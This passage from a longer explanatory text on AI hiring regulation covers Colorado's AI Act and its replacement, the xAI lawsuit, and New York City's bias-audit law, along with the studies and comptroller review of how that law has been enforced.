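Colorado's 2024 Act was the first comprehensive state AI law in the United States. According to the legal blog Byte Back (2026), it required deployers and "developers", the Act's term for providers, to use reasonable care.

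Governor Jared Polis signed the Act despite "reservations", according to the advocacy group EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). Lawmakers then failed to agree on amendments and instead postponed the Act until June 30, 2026.

Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado over its AI Act on April 9, 2026. xAI argued that the Act compelled speech, regulated companies outside the state, was too vague, and violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. The federal government joined the case on xAI's side 15 days later. In its announcement, the Justice Department (2026) relied on equal protection, which limits a state's power to treat people differently by race or sex.

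The department's argument extends the reasoning behind President Trump's order against disparate impact, which is that fear of liability pushes companies to balance groups. The department argues that by requiring companies to look for gaps and prevent them, the state makes them treat people according to race, whether or not a court has found anything unlawful. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* (2026) quotes the department's complaint, in which the department warns that "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance".

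The strength of this argument depends on what the company adjusts. If it sets a lower pass mark for one race, it plainly treats people differently by race. But the maker of the hospital software narrowed a racial gap by replacing the software's cost label, without scoring anyone by race. The argument is much weaker against that kind of correction, which a duty of reasonable care would often call for.

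The department's second objection was that the Act exempted discrimination meant to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". An employer could have argued that a model favouring women was lawful under the Act, while one favouring men was not. This objection is harder to answer than the first because it doesn't depend on how companies would respond to a gap. Lawmakers could have addressed it by deleting the exemption and keeping the duty.

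No court ruled on either point. In May 2026 lawmakers replaced the Act with a bill that had broad bipartisan support, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*. The lawsuit may have added pressure, but lawmakers had been trying to revise the Act since 2024.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) drops the duty of care and relies mainly on disclosure. From January 1, 2027, developers must tell deployers about a system's intended uses, known limitations and, as far as they know them, the categories of training data. They must also announce important updates. Deployers must notify people that they use such a system. If the system influences a decision against someone, the deployer must explain the system's role within 30 days. The person may then correct factual errors and ask for a human review, which the deployer must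 provide "to the extent commercially reasonable".

If an employer in Colorado rejects the player from the women's football team next year, she will learn that software influenced the decision and can find out who made the software. Derek Mobley had to infer that software was involved from a rejection that arrived in the middle of the night. She can correct a wrong date on her CV but not her score, because the right to correction excludes predictions and scores. Nobody has to tell her how other women fared, and neither the employer nor the vendor has to test how women fare.

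The new law strengthens her position in one respect, by stating that a developer can be liable under Colorado's discrimination laws if a deployer used the system as the developer intended and the system influenced an unlawful decision. Mobley's lawyers have spent years arguing that a vendor can be liable. Courts must divide liability between the developer and the deployer according to fault, and neither can use a contract to make the other pay for its own discrimination. However, a company whose language model ends up inside a hiring tool is not a "developer" if it did not know about that use.

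Only the attorney general can enforce the disclosure duties. A company that can still fix a violation normally gets 60 days to do so before the state sues, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. Lawmakers gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first fiscal year, assuming the law would require two-fifths of a full-time post.

On April 27, the court in the xAI case approved a pause on enforcement that the state had agreed to. The attorney general cannot enforce the 2024 Act or any replacement passed in the same session, or investigate violations of either, until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. xAI has until 28 days after the state adopts its final rules to make that request. If the state adopts them on the last permitted day, January 1, 2027, xAI could wait until January 29 to file. Read literally, the order also permanently protects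 companies from enforcement over anything they do during the pause.

The attorney general published draft rules on August 11 and scheduled a hearing for October 26, according to the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026). Byte Back reports that the draft defines when a system "materially influences" a decision and what counts as a meaningful human review. The second definition matters because a reviewer who approves every score would add little protection.

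Other states have built more directly on their existing discrimination laws. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions and has banned discriminatory uses of it, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). Since October 2025, rules from California's Civil Rights Council have required employers to keep data from automated hiring systems for four years, which could preserve some of the evidence claimants now lack.

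### New York City's compulsory audits

The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 144 of 2021* took effect in July 2023 and was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. An employer that uses a covered tool must get an independent audit every year, post a summary of the results and notify applicants. The auditor calculates the impact ratio for each sex, each racial group and each combination of the two. If the tool produces scores instead of selections, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median.

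The law sets no minimum for the ratio. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 has complied, although a claimant may be able to use that ratio as evidence in a lawsuit under other laws.

The law also covers a tool only if its score counts for more than any other factor in the decision. An employer that ranks applicants by the score alone needs an audit, but one that uses the same software and gives the score and an interview equal weight does not. Outsiders can't see what weight an employer gives a score, so they can't tell whether the law applies.

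Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. The students found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law did not apply to them. A missing audit proves neither compliance nor a violation, since the employer may not have used a covered tool, and Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

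The published audits looked reassuring, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But employers with bad results had a reason to keep them private, and auditors interviewed for a companion study described clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down an audit with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) reports less reassuring results from a later and larger collection of 116 audits, gathered over more than a year. In 53% of them, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier result because each audit contains many ratios, and a single low one is enough to put the audit in the 53%.

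Many of the audits could not have revealed much about the employer that posted them. The law lets employers pool their data, which can hide disparities and may leave an audit with few or none of the employer's own applicants. If there is too little real data, the auditor may use test data instead. Some auditors generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores average out the same for every group, so such a test cannot detect bias in the real tool.

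Missing information about race and sex was even more common, affecting 83% of the audits. Suppose a tool selects 45 of 100 applicants known to be Black, and the most-selected group has a selection rate of 50%. The impact ratio is 45% divided by 50%, or 0.9. Now suppose another 50 applicants did not state their race, and all of them were Black. If the tool rejected them all, the true selection rate for Black applicants would be 45 out of 150, or 30%, and the ratio would be 0.6. If it selected them all, the ratio would be 1.27.

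Gerchick and colleagues calculated such ranges for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants probably don't all belong to one group. When they assumed that missing applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others, the share fell to 28%. Collecting more complete data would narrow the range but bring back the privacy problem that Article 4a tries to manage.

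### What the state comptroller found

The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings, published in December 2025. The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed the posted audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations.

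According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the review's findings concerned the quality and publication of the audits, the auditors' independence, and their data and methods. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which sells such audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement. All 32 companies had posted something, so the review could not identify employers that had failed to post a required audit.

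The city relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the test calls that the comptroller's staff made to its complaint line never reached the department. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer.

Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 over a year. If the city catches one violation in 17, the expected fine for a year-long violation is about $32,000, even if the city always imposes the maximum. An employer with a bad audit may reasonably fear a discrimination lawsuit more than the fine.

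The city replied that it had seen no evidence of widespread violations and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It agreed to adopt ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better training and closer reviews of audits. But it refused to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to investigate all 17 potential violations. Wright and colleagues had read the law as giving the city no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the comptroller concluded that the city has that power and rarely uses it.

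Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that the law had led some employers to stop using the tools, even though the city had not taken action against anyone. Applicants gained only if the recruiters who replaced the software were less biased than it was.

### Whether weak results count against binding rules

Opponents of regulation can point out that each of these governments delivered less than it promised. Colorado repealed its duty of care before it took effect, the EU postponed its data duties within a week of the deadline, and New York hardly enforced its audit requirement. Gerchick and colleagues cite research finding that industry lobbying shaped the New York law's definition of a covered tool and its omission of traits such as disability and age. If lobbying, lawsuits and small budgets usually weaken rules, self-regulation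 should be compared with the rules governments actually produce.

A weak rule can also mislead applicants by producing official-looking documents that give them false reassurance. One vendor claimed that its audit had ensured its screening features were free from any bias, but the published version did not give the number of applicants in each group.

Supporters can reply that New York never tried the kind of rule they want. Its law placed the duty on employers, who often lack access to the vendor's model and training data. It let them decide whether they were covered, did not require them to correct disparities, and relied on complaints from applicants who could not see those disparities. Lawmakers could change each of these features. They could require an audit from the vendor of any tool sold for screening applicants, regardless of how much weight employers give its scores. Gerchick and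 colleagues also recommend that employers send every audit to the enforcement agency, which would publish them all in one place, and that old audits stay online.

The comptroller's review favors the supporters' position on enforcement. The city and the comptroller examined the same companies' audits, and the comptroller found 17 times as many potential problems. Some may not be violations, but the audits evidently contained enough to justify a closer look.

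New York's record is therefore good evidence that a duty to publish achieves little if companies can decide that it doesn't apply to them and officials rarely check. It doesn't show much about whether providers would build less biased systems if the law made them examine their data, and Article 10, which contains that duty, does not yet bind anyone. The opponents' argument is stronger as a forecast that lawmakers will weaken the next rule too. That may well happen, and supporters who expect a strict rule to survive need a reason to think so.

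More evidence should come from Colorado, if the court lets enforcement begin. From January 2028, the attorney general must report each year how many cases the office has brought against developers and deployers, and how many companies it allowed to correct a violation first. Those figures will show whether the office is enforcing the law, but not whether the systems treat people more equally, because the law does not require companies to measure that.
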